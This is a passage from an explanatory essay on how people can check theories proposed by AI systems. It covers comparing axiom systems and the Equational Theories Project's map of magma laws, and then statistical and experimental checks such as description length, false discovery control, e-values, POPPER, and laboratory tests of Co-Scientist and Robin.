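- Three objects in a circle, each less than the next, break only the second.
- A single object that is not less than itself breaks only the third.

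One system is stronger than another if it proves all of the other's axioms but not vice versa. Suppose we add a fourth axiom: for any two different things, one is less than the other. The new system is stronger, because two separate copies of the whole numbers satisfy the first three axioms but not the fourth. In many pairs of systems, neither is stronger, because each proves something the other doesn't.

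One system is interpretable in another if we can translate its terms so that its axioms become theorems of the other. To interpret hyperbolic geometry in Euclid's, for example, we draw a circle in Euclid's plane and let "point" mean a point inside it and "line" mean a chord. Through a point off a chord, we can draw many chords that never meet the first, as hyperbolic geometry requires. With a suitable definition of distance, the other axioms hold too. Any contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would therefore translate into one in Euclid's, so hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclid's is.

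Two systems are equivalent under a change of vocabulary if we can translate the theorems of each into theorems of the other, and translating a statement there and back gives an equivalent statement. A theory of order written with "less than" and one written with "less than or equal to" are a simple case, because we can define each relation from the other.

Other equivalences are much harder to spot. In 1938 Alfred Tarski found that one law about subtraction captures the whole theory of commutative groups, which people normally state with several axioms about addition:

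x = y − (z − (x − (y − z)))

We can recover addition from subtraction by defining x + y as x − ((y − y) − y). According to *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians took another three decades to find all the laws of the same length equivalent to Tarski's.

### Sorting a pile of systems

Suppose an AI proposes thousands of axiom systems. A reasonable procedure is:

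1. Run an automated theorem prover on each system to look for a contradiction, and discard the system if it finds one.
2. Run a model finder, a program that looks for a finite collection of objects satisfying the axioms. If it finds one, the system is consistent.
3. If both searches fail, try to prove that the system is consistent provided that some trusted system is.
4. Group together systems that imply each other, or that are equivalent under a change of vocabulary, and keep one from each group.
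5. Work out which of the survivors imply which others, and arrange them by strength.

Step 3 usually needs an expert. *Vopěnka's Principle without Choice* (2026) contains an example from set theory. Vopěnka's Principle is a strong axiom about infinite collections, and ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The proof starts with a model of ZF plus the principle. A construction that goes back to Paul Cohen extends this to a model with an infinite set that contains no endless list of different members. The axiom of choice would guarantee such a list, so choice fails in the new model, but Vopěnka's Principle still holds. The paper also shows that a model can satisfy both the principle and choice. So if ZF with Vopěnka's Principle is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the axiom of choice.

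### What Gödel's theorem and undecidability rule out

The "if" in that result is unavoidable. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a program can list. So if an AI-made system of this kind proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

Gödel's theorem still allows one system to prove another consistent. The Aperiodical (2024) reported a Lean proof of the consistency of New Foundations, W. V. Quine's alternative set theory, in which the axiom of choice is false. The proof is only as trustworthy as Lean's logic, but many people already trust that logic. Set theorists also use Gödel's theorem to rank systems. If system S proves system T consistent, then T can't prove S consistent unless T is inconsistent.

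Undecidability limits the first two steps. No program can determine for every axiom system whether it is consistent. Even when each system has a single equation as its axiom, no program can determine for every pair whether one implies the other. But running a prover and a model finder side by side will settle many cases:

| Does A imply B? | Search for a proof | Search for a finite counterexample |
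|---|---|---|
| Yes | Eventually succeeds | Never succeeds |
| No, and a finite model shows it | Never succeeds | Eventually succeeds |
| No, but only infinite models show it | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |

If equation A implies equation B, a finite number of substitutions using A turns one side of B into the other, so the proof search eventually succeeds. But it may take longer than anyone can wait, and a failed search doesn't show which row applies.

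People are most likely to be needed for the case in the last row. The three axioms for "less than" cause a similar problem for a model finder because they have no finite model. From any object, we can always move to a greater one, and the first two axioms prevent us from ever returning to an earlier one.

### Twenty-two million comparisons

In September 2024 Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, in which more than fifty people compared thousands of simple systems. Each system has one operation, written ◇, that combines two objects into one, and a single law, an equation that holds for all values of its variables. Mathematicians call a collection of objects with such an operation a magma. There are 4,694 laws with at most four uses of ◇, not counting tautologies and laws that differ only in how they are written. The goal was to determine for every ordered pair of different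 laws whether the first implies the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

None of these laws can lead to a contradiction, because a magma with only one object satisfies every equation. But some laws hold only in a magma with one object. For example, if x = y ◇ z for all x, y and z, every x must equal the same thing, so there is only one object. Bolan and colleagues found that 1,496 of the laws have this property. Each of them implies all the others, so they account for about 86% of the 8.2 million true implications (counting each law's implication of itself). A program that ranked systems by how many theorems follow from them would therefore put these laws first, even though they are the least useful.

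Participants used simple logic to deduce many of the answers from others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but not C, then B can't imply C either. Swapping the two sides of every ◇ in both laws also doesn't change whether one implies the other. With these rules, participants needed direct proofs of only 10,657 true implications, and Lean proofs that 586,925 others were false.

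An implication between two laws is false if even one magma satisfies the first but not the second. Rock–paper–scissors shows that the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, doesn't imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. Let x ◇ y be the winner when x plays against y, and let x ◇ x be x. The winner doesn't depend on the order, so the operation is commutative. But it isn't associative, because (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock.

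One such table refutes 459,400 implications if it satisfies 100 laws and breaks the other 4,594. Participants used computers to test all of the roughly 4.3 billion tables with two to four objects, which took 165 processor-hours. Of these tables, 524 were enough to refute 13.6 million implications, about 98% of the false ones. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five objects, and testing them all at the same speed would take over a million processor-years.

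For larger tables, participants searched only those given by a simple formula. For example, they wanted to know whether this law implies x = x ◇ x:

x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y)

Let the objects be the numbers 0 to 10, and let x ◇ y be the remainder when x + 7y is divided by 11. The right-hand side is then 56x + 22y, which leaves the same remainder as x, so the law holds. But x ◇ x is 8x, so the second law fails. With 11 objects, a search over formulas of the form ax + by has only 121 cases to try, compared with 11¹²¹ possible tables.

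Automated provers, mainly Vampire and Prover9, proved the true implications. Prover9 can derive all the consequences of almost any law within a second. Because provers can have bugs, participants converted the provers' output into Lean proofs. Participants also made mistakes when entering problems. Misplacing "for all" sometimes caused a prover to return false proofs of an implication that was still open.

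### The cases that needed people

By 16 October 2024, a few weeks after the launch, only 362 of the 22 million questions were still unanswered. Answering these and formalising everything in Lean took until 14 April 2025.

Some of the difficult cases were in the last row of the table. Take these two laws:

- x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z)
- x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x

In a finite magma, the first law implies the second. Under the first law, repeating two operations, "combine with z on the right" and "combine with y on the left", gives back x. Because the magma is finite, both operations must then be reversible, so doing them in the opposite order also gives x. Setting all the variables equal gives the second law.

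This reasoning fails for infinite collections. Doubling, for example, never gives the same result for two different whole numbers, but it can't be reversed for every whole number, because no whole number doubles to 3. Participants found a counterexample that no search of finite tables could have found. It uses the integers, with x ◇ y defined as 2x minus y/2, where y/2 is rounded down. The first law always holds, but the second fails at x = 1, where its right-hand side is 0.

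About two dozen false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months to settle and formalise, and its Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long. ChatGPT helped to resolve one law by guessing a set of rewriting rules, but on most of the difficult cases language models added nothing to what participants had already thought of. These models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might do much better.

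A small neural network predicted the answers with 99.7% accuracy after training on 60% of them. Its predictions could help people decide what to try first, but about 66,000 of them would be wrong, far more than the number of difficult questions.

### How the results fitted together

Contributors submitted results to one online repository. Before organisers merged a contribution, software compiled the Lean code, replayed the proofs and ran a second checker, lean4lean. Organisers also reviewed the definitions, because Lean can't check whether they match their intended meaning. Contributors could work in parallel without trusting or even understanding each other's methods.

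Ordinary programs, running outside Lean, extended the formal results to all 22 million pairs, so the full map also depends on those programs being correct. Bolan and colleagues say that a single Lean theorem could in principle cover all the pairs.

The final map sorts the 4,694 laws into 1,415 groups of equivalent laws. For finite magmas, no method settled one implication and its mirror image, and *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) still listed the question as open in March.

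That paper applied a simpler version of the procedure to 990 laws, starting by running Prover9 for one second on each implication. It found a finite counterexample to every false implication. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) studied associative operations and allowed several laws at once. It also found no implication that holds for finite collections but fails for infinite ones. The original project therefore seems to have been harder than some related problems.

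The 57,882 laws with five uses of ◇ are harder to classify. For 96 of them, the only finite models have a single object, and nobody knew whether infinite models existed. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) describes infinite magmas through finite lists of rules that a program can use to produce a proof, and reports 28 new classifications. It also cites tests in which the strongest AI reasoning model solved none of the problems that required constructing a mathematical model.

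### Programs that invent concepts

The Equational Theories Project started with a complete list of short laws, but programs that invent their own concepts and conjectures need rules for discarding dull ones.

AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, began with about a hundred basic concepts and some 250 rules of thumb for changing them and scoring how interesting they were. One rule was to generalise any concept that had very few examples. When AM found that two randomly chosen lists were rarely equal, it loosened "equal" to "the same length", which led it to numbers. It later reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but it couldn't prove anything. Critics, and later Lenat, pointed out that its programming language was well suited to elementary mathematics, so small changes to its code often produced sensible concepts.

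Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, used a theorem prover and a model finder. If two concepts had the same examples, HR conjectured that they were equivalent. It then tried to prove the conjecture, and rated conjectures with very easy proofs as less interesting. HR came up with refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, eight has four divisors and is divisible by four. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990.

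Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It kept a new inequality only if it held for every graph in its collection and, for at least one of those graphs, gave a tighter bound than all the earlier conjectures. If someone found a counterexample, that graph was added to the collection. This rule takes little computation and removes a lot of repetition. Graffiti's conjectures attracted mathematicians including Paul Erdős, but an inequality can pass the rule without being important to anyone.

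In 2025 George Tsoukalas and colleagues used a language model to write such rules. In their system, FERMAT, the model writes small programs that score how interesting a concept is, and an evolutionary search keeps the programs that lead to better discoveries. These programs did better than hand-written rules at rediscovering elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields. Rediscovery is a sensible test because the answers are known, but it rewards programs for favouring the kinds of concepts mathematicians have found interesting in the past, and may penalise them for giving high scores to good new ones.

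### The Partition Principle

The Partition Principle belongs to a much stronger system than any single law about ◇. *Iterating PP-packages without Choice* (Gilson, 2026) traces the question of whether the principle is equivalent to the axiom of choice to 1906, when Bertrand Russell conjectured that it is. *On the Partition Principle* (Karagila) calls this the oldest open problem in set theory.

The easy direction is proving that the axiom of choice implies the Partition Principle. If A maps onto B, the axiom lets us pick, for each member of B, one member of A that maps to it. This gives a one-to-one map from B into A, as the principle requires.

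To show that the reverse implication fails, someone has to construct a model of ZF in which the Partition Principle holds and choice doesn't. The construction in the Vopěnka example won't work, because the Partition Principle fails there too. If it held, every infinite set S would have an endless list of different members, and Cohen's set has no such list. Sending each finite list of different members of S to its length maps these lists onto the whole numbers. The Partition Principle then gives a one-to-one map from the whole numbers back to the lists, and so an endless series of different finite lists. Joining them up and deleting repeats gives an endless list of different members of S.

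Experts had already spent time on claimed solutions. In *Flow and the Partition Principle*, Karagila describes two weeks of careful reading in 2020 to assess a paper that used a new formal theory called Flow. The problem stayed open. Gilson (2025) presented another attempt in *Partition Principle without Choice via Symmetric Iterations and Sheaf-Toposes* and withdrew it in January 2026.

OpenAI's preprint had a Lean proof, so it is far more likely to be valid than the earlier attempts, if the formal statement accurately expresses the original claim. Experts disagree about its value. Karagila, who refused to award the whisky, wrote that readers should be "very angry at OpenAI". By mid-November, most of the people Karagila had talked to were in no hurry to read the October papers, and mathematicians were debating whether they needed to decipher them at all.

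Someone mapping which axioms imply which needs only a yes or no from an independence proof, but set theorists often care more about how the model was built. When Cohen proved in 1963 that ZF doesn't imply the axiom of choice, he introduced forcing, a technique that set theorists have since used to settle many other questions. If OpenAI's proof contains a technique like that, nobody will benefit from it until someone reads the proof closely enough to extract it.

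### Which systems deserve study

Provers can't settle whether to adopt the axiom of choice, because the other axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (Blass and Kulshreshtha, 2025) discusses common objections to the axiom and presents three kinds of reasons to accept it. Most mathematicians find the axiom too useful to give up. For instance, it guarantees that every vector space has a basis. But it also implies that a ball can be split into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size.

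Comparing systems can sometimes make it easier to choose between them. Set theorists had two attractive axioms about infinite sets, Martin's maximum and one called (*), and didn't know whether they were compatible. Briggs's *A Note On Mathematical Axioms (With Regard To Sizes Of Infinity)* quotes a *Quanta* article in which Ralf Schindler says that both "feel right and natural" and asks "which one do you choose?" David Asperó and Schindler proved that a strong form of Martin's maximum implies (*), so people who like both axioms can accept both. Some took this as evidence that both are true, but it is weak evidence on its own because an inconsistent axiom would also imply (*).

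Another way to choose is to start from something people already value. Bolan and colleagues searched the 298 million laws with up to eight uses of ◇ for ones that exactly describe division in groups, the structures that mathematicians use to study symmetry. They found 179, plus 21 that work at least for finite collections and 13 they couldn't settle. This leaves a couple of hundred candidates, but the method can't find a structure that nobody has thought of.

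According to *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* (2026), one benefit of Tao's exhaustive approach is that exotic, largely unexplored theories suddenly look meaningful. One candidate is the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ (z ◇ y)). Every finite magma that project participants found for it has n² or 2n² elements for some whole number n, but nobody has proved that this must be so. The law also generalises a structure that Donald Knuth studied decades ago, and it can be interpreted in terms of graphs. An automated prover processes it in the same way as the rest of the 4,694 laws, but the unexplained pattern and the links to other mathematics gave people a reason to look at it more closely.

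## Testing empirical theories when there is no proof to check

Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry are both consistent, but only measurements can show which one describes the space around us. Testing any empirical theory likewise requires measurements. AI systems can propose such theories much faster than laboratories can test them, so people first have to judge most of them against existing data, which usually fit more than one theory.

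### Why several theories fit the same data

Suppose a gardener notices that seedlings by a sunny window grow faster than seedlings in a dim hallway, but the window is also warmer. Light could be the cause, or warmth, or the seedlings might need both. All three theories fit, and growing a thousand more seedlings in the same two places wouldn't show which is right. The gardener has to change the conditions, for example by moving some seedlings to a bright, cold room. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, says that researchers studying a system with hidden parts likewise usually can't identify the right model by watching the system, but can by interfering with it.

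Numerical data have another problem, which is that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. It matters most in symbolic regression, where a program searches through equations and adjusts their constants to fit the data. Suppose someone times eight pendulums to the nearest hundredth of a second:

| Length L (metres) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.96 | 2.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
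| Swing time T (seconds) | 0.42 | 0.79 | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.02 | 2.40 | 2.80 | 3.22 |

A program might return these six equations, where a and b are fitted constants. The length of each equation is the number of constants, variables and operations in it.

| Equation | Length (symbols) | Typical error (seconds) | Description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 0.918 | 78 |
| T = aL | 3 | 0.501 | 76 |
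| T = a√L | 4 | 0.0122 | 41 |
| T = a + bL | 5 | 0.194 | 84 |
| T = a√L + b | 6 | 0.0121 | 57 |
| Polynomial with powers up to L⁷ | 29 | 0 | 167 |

We can discard T = a + bL because T = a√L is both shorter and more accurate. No candidate is both shorter and more accurate than any of the other five equations. These five make up the Pareto front, which shows the best accuracy available at each length but isn't enough to decide which equation to believe.

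To choose one, we need to penalize length. A theory's description length is the number of bits it takes to write down the data by writing the equation and then its errors. In the table, each symbol takes 3 bits and each constant another 10, which is enough for three digits. If an equation's largest error is e hundredths of a second, each error is one of 2e + 1 possible values, so it takes log₂(2e + 1) bits. For T = a√L, the symbols take 12 bits, the constant 10 and the eight errors about 19, for a total of about 41.

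Writing out the eight times with no theory would take 80 bits. The polynomial fits them perfectly but takes twice as many bits to write down. It also predicts that a pendulum 3.24 metres long will take −41 seconds to swing, while T = a√L correctly predicts 3.6 seconds.

The size of the penalty for complexity is a matter of convention, and other penalties favour the shorter equation less decisively. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Murphy uses, is n ln(S/n) + k ln n for n measurements, k constants and a total squared error of S. Adding b to the square-root equation lowers the first term by 0.14 and raises the second by 2.08. Murphy weights each theory by e^(−BIC/2), which favours the shorter equation by only about 2.6 to 1. The longer equation could even be correct if the person with the stopwatch always presses it slightly late.

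Good predictions don't guarantee the right equation. Murphy used simulated enzyme reactions to compare the Model Discovery Agent (MDA) with a method that combines a language model and PySR, a symbolic regression program. In one reaction, MDA found the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors, and its predictions still passed the test. The PySR method's equation, which included temperature to the power of 25.8 and a constant of about 10⁻⁶⁹, failed badly. In another reaction, MDA chose a law of the wrong form and failed, while the PySR method passed with an equation close to the true law.

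### Ten thousand hypotheses

When an AI tests many hypotheses, some can pass by luck, even with a penalty for length. Statisticians usually measure luck with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the effect doesn't exist. By convention, many fields accept a hypothesis when p is below 0.05. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that does exist.

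Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and tests each at a 5% significance level with a power of 0.8. On average, 80 of the 100 true hypotheses pass, and so do 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 80 of the 575 hypotheses that pass, or about 14%, are true. The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge that filters proofs, and the base rate matters just as much.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it also rejects most true hypotheses. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a compromise that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. To keep it at or below q among m hypotheses:

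1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × q ÷ m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and accept the first k hypotheses.

For example, take ten hypotheses with p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.042, 0.045 and five above 0.2. With q = 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, which is 0.05, so we accept the first five hypotheses. This includes the fourth, although its p-value of 0.042 is above its own limit of 0.04.

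Here is what each rule would do to the 10,000 hypotheses. The last two rows assume that the test results follow a bell curve.

| Rule | True hypotheses accepted | False hypotheses accepted | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| p below 0.05, then again on new data | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 10% | about 18 | about 2 | 90% |
| Bonferroni (p below 0.000005) | about 4 | almost none | 99% |

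Repeating the test on new data looks like the best tradeoff here, since it takes only 575 extra tests and keeps most of the true hypotheses. But new data can be expensive, and a second test with the same design flaw will produce the same error.

All these corrections depend on knowing how many hypotheses the AI tried, so outsiders can't apply them without a log of every test. If the AI tested 10,000 hypotheses and its report describes only the best one, a p-value of 0.0001 will look impressive, though we would expect about one of 9,900 false hypotheses to do that well by chance. Ding and colleagues reviewed 24 automated research systems and found that code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

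### Evidence that can accumulate

Researchers often want to look at their results as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with ordinary p-values produces too many false positives. When there is no real effect, someone who checks after each of ten equal batches of data and stops the first time p is below 0.05 will still find one about 19% of the time.

An e-value does allow it. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the effect doesn't exist. We can think of it as what £1 becomes when we bet it against "no effect" at fair odds. For example, suppose we suspect that a coin lands heads 80% of the time. We multiply our stake by 1.6 after each head and by 0.4 after each tail. If the coin is fair, these multipliers average 1, so we can't expect to make money. Five heads in a row turn £1 into £10.49.

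If there is no effect, the chance that the stake ever reaches £10 is at most one in ten, however long we keep betting. So we can multiply e-values from successive experiments, choose each experiment based on the earlier ones, and stop whenever we like. If we accept a hypothesis only when the product reaches 1/α, the chance of accepting a false one is at most α.

### Sequential falsification with POPPER

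Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER on this idea. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. The user gives it a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune signalling protein). It then works in rounds:

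1. One AI agent derives a measurable consequence and designs a test of it. The agent sees which tables and columns are available but not the data in them, so it can't pick a test that it knows will succeed.
2. An AI judge discards tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis.
3. A second agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value.
4. The system converts this to an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It stops when the product reaches 10, for a 10% error limit, or when it runs out of attempts.

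The formula for converting a p-value p to an e-value is e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. The published example is consistent with κ = ½, which gives e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.25 then gives e = 1, which leaves the evidence unchanged, and a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach e = 10.

For ZAP70, the first test looked for physical contact between the gene's protein and the interleukin-2 system. It gave p = 1, which halved the stake to 0.5. The second found that the gene's activity correlates with that of related genes (p = 0.0088), and this raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave p = 0.00047 and a final value of 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. (The listed p-values alone would give about 61.5, so the system seems to have counted the third test as p = 1.)

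Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which destroys any relationship between the columns. With the false-positive limit set at 10%, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false hypotheses in three collections, and between 58% and 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance judge, its false-positive rate rose to 34% and 30% on the two genetic collections. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the rate reached 78% on one of them. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as POPPER on the interleukin-2 hypotheses but took nearly ten times as long.

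Shuffling the data makes these tests easier than real research. A gene may correlate with interleukin-2 simply because both are active in immune cells, which could be mistaken for evidence that the gene regulates it. Shuffling removes such correlations, so POPPER's false-positive rate on false hypotheses in unshuffled data could be much higher than 10%. POPPER also tries to refute the claim that there is no relationship, which is much easier to refute than a rival theory.

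The 10% limit applies to each hypothesis separately. If POPPER accepted 59% of true hypotheses and 8.5% of false ones, under 7% of the hypotheses it accepted from our 10,000 would be true. Huang and colleagues leave the control of false discoveries to future work, but in 2022 Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published a method for it, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. If we used it to accept 50 of 10,000 hypotheses with a false discovery rate of 10%, each would need an e-value of at least 2,000 instead of 10, which three tests with p = 0.0015 each would be enough to reach.

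### Choosing the experiment that separates the theories

The best next experiment is usually one on which the surviving theories disagree. Expected information gain measures this. It is the uncertainty about an experiment's result, minus the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which theory was true. For an experiment with two possible results, one of which has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

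H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose we assign the three seedling theories probabilities of 50% (light is the cause), 20% (warmth is the cause) and 30% (both are needed). Seedlings vary, so even the right theory predicts the result correctly only 90% of the time. If we knew which theory was right, our uncertainty about the result would therefore still be H(0.9), or 0.47 bits.

| Experiment | If light matters | If warmth matters | If both are needed | Chance of fast growth | Expected information gain |
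|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, warm room | fast | fast | fast | 90% | 0 bits |
| Bright, cold room | fast | slow | slow | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Dark, warm room | slow | fast | slow | 26% | 0.36 bits |

The bright, warm room can't help us choose between the three theories, because they all predict the same result there. The bright, cold room is the most informative. If the seedlings there grow fast, the probability that light is the cause rises from 50% to 90%. If they grow slowly, that probability falls to 10%, and the theory that seedlings need both light and warmth becomes the most probable, at 54%. But if cooling a room costs twice as much as darkening one, the dark, warm room gives more information for the money.

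Murphy's MDA uses an approximation of this rule. In the enzyme tests, it starts with three measurements, nine standard candidate laws and up to 12 more proposed by a language model. It then chooses 22 more experiments where the predictions of the best-fitting laws so far differ most. With the same number of experiments, it predicted new results more accurately than the PySR method or a language model that made predictions directly from the data. The comparison covers only 115 of the 171 attempted runs, because PySR couldn't be scored at every stage in the rest. All the reactions were simulated, so the experiments cost almost nothing and never went wrong.

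Expected information gain considers only the theories on the list. If the gardener waters the window seedlings more often, and would do the same in the bright, cold room, the experiment would favour the wrong theory. MDA prompts the language model for new laws when its best law predicts poorly, and in one run a law added after 15 experiments sharply reduced the error. But a shared mistake can go undetected if every experiment relies on it. DeBardeleben therefore recommends that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind a whole programme. For the seedlings, that would mean giving them all the same amount of water.

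### What happened in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin are AI systems that propose hypotheses in biomedicine, and laboratories have tested some of their proposals. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, and Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, report the following results:

| System and goal | Proposed | Tested | Worked in cells or tissue | Who chose what to test |
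|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, existing drugs for leukaemia | 30 on the shortlist | 5 | 3 | Oncologists |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | a ranked list | 3 | 1 | Experts |
| Co-Scientist, targets for liver fibrosis | a ranked list | 3 | 2 | Experts |
| Robin, drugs for an eye disease, first round | 30 | 5 | at least 1 | Researchers, who took Robin's top five |
| Robin, second round | a new list | 10 | at least 1 | Researchers |

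Success rates such as three out of five are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the untested proposals, because both systems had ranked their own ideas in tournaments between pairs, and experts then picked the most promising of Co-Scientist's. With only five drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if they were a random sample. The counts also don't show how well the same experts would have done without AI, or how many randomly chosen drugs would have passed. Researchers could check the latter at little cost by including a few random drugs from Co-Scientist's list of 2,300, without telling the people who run the tests which ones they are.

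The standard for saying that a drug "worked" was also low. The success in the second leukaemia run was KIRA6, which Gottweis and colleagues tested on four types of leukaemia cell and one type of non-cancerous cell. The drug halved the viability of the most sensitive leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar and that of the non-cancerous cells at 180, which is a promising gap. But two other leukaemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough for them would harm the non-cancerous cells even more. Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first run, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with heavily treated leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist proposed it for newly diagnosed patients instead, and nobody can test that idea in a dish. Nature Asia notes that treatments suggested by Robin would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

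AI can also misjudge the result of an experiment. Robin's best candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that makes retinal cells clear away debris faster. Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to choose which cells to count in this kind of experiment, and their choices can change the result. Both analyses found that the drug works, but the difference in the size of the effect would matter a great deal to a doctor. Later work on Robin added tests in primary human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, according to FutureHouse (2025).

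One test of Co-Scientist avoided the problem of choosing what to try. Researchers asked it how certain genetic elements that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer in experiments but hadn't published it. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. Testing an AI against unpublished results is fair, but it can only show that the AI finds what people have already found.

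Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, analyses datasets that scientists give it but runs no laboratory experiments. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report that independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of the system's reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for those from the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. These percentages imply that only 19 interpretations were checked and 11 were judged accurate, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Interpretations are the part of a report closest to a theory, so readers should check them first. Three of the seven discoveries the paper highlights reproduce findings that other scientists had already made.

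Theories about software are much easier to test, because the experiments can run on a computer. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes explanations of how AI models work and tests them by altering the models. For example, the system proposed that one small component of a language model helps the model answer questions about what another person believes. Switching off that component reduced the model's accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34%, but barely changed its performance at the ordinary text prediction it was trained for. The system then checks whether its conclusions hold with other methods, datasets and models.

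In physical science, people still connect most of the steps. Ding and colleagues reviewed language-model systems, most of them for computational research, and found none that ran a full cycle of proposing and testing with an external check on its results. This is beginning to change. In August 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor, which followed Co-Scientist's recipe to make a layered two-dimensional material (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*). But faster experiments won't help if the system misinterprets the results. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

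### Letting Lean check the reasoning

Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, even when there is no proof that the theory is true. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) proposes that people approve the assumptions and leave everything after that to the machine. An AI agent turns a scientific question into a mathematical model, lists the assumptions it had to add, and writes a Lean proof of the answer. Once Lean accepts the proof, a scientist reads the assumptions and the conclusion, then approves them or sends them back.

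They tried this with two agents, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on four small problems: drawing balls from a box, estimating the number of fish in a lake, deciding when to salt water as it heats to a boil, and predicting how long coffee takes to cool. Both agents got all four right. Across the eight runs, people had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines, or about 13%. One run on the fish problem had the longest set of assumptions and conclusions, at 97 lines. It also took six rounds of human review, so the real saving was smaller than the line counts suggest.

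The approach can't prove a theory from data, because no number of observations logically implies a general law. Medvedev and colleagues therefore add assumptions, such as a probability model, from which a conclusion does follow. The conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions. Suppose a scientist approves the assumption that a pendulum's swing time is proportional to its length. If a one-metre pendulum takes 2 seconds, Lean will correctly confirm that it follows from this assumption that a four-metre one takes 8 seconds, even though it really takes 4.

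A false assumption can be hard to notice. Suppose a box holds 50 balls, and the first ten drawn are all black. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the number of black balls varies smoothly from box to box (a beta-binomial distribution), the chance that the next ball is black is about 82%. If instead 80% of boxes hold 40 black balls and the rest hold 27 or 28, the average and standard deviation are practically the same, but the chance is 75%. Lean would accept either derivation, so only someone who knows about the boxes can say which assumption is right.

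Assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case Lean will accept a proof of anything. A scientist who reads them one at a time could approve every line and miss the contradiction. It would help if the agent also produced an example in which all the assumptions hold, as logicians do to show that axioms are consistent. Medvedev and colleagues didn't measure how often people approve bad assumptions. Someone could find out by planting a few false ones among the 97 lines and counting how many the reviewers catch.

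## Ranking candidates by novelty, promise and importance

Refereeing a proof, checking a list of assumptions and running an experiment all take hours, so people have to decide which candidates to examine first. Most people find it easier to say which of two candidates is better than to score each one out of ten. Judges may also use the scale differently, so that one gives a 7 where another gives a 5. Statisticians have long known how to turn many pairwise comparisons into a ranking.

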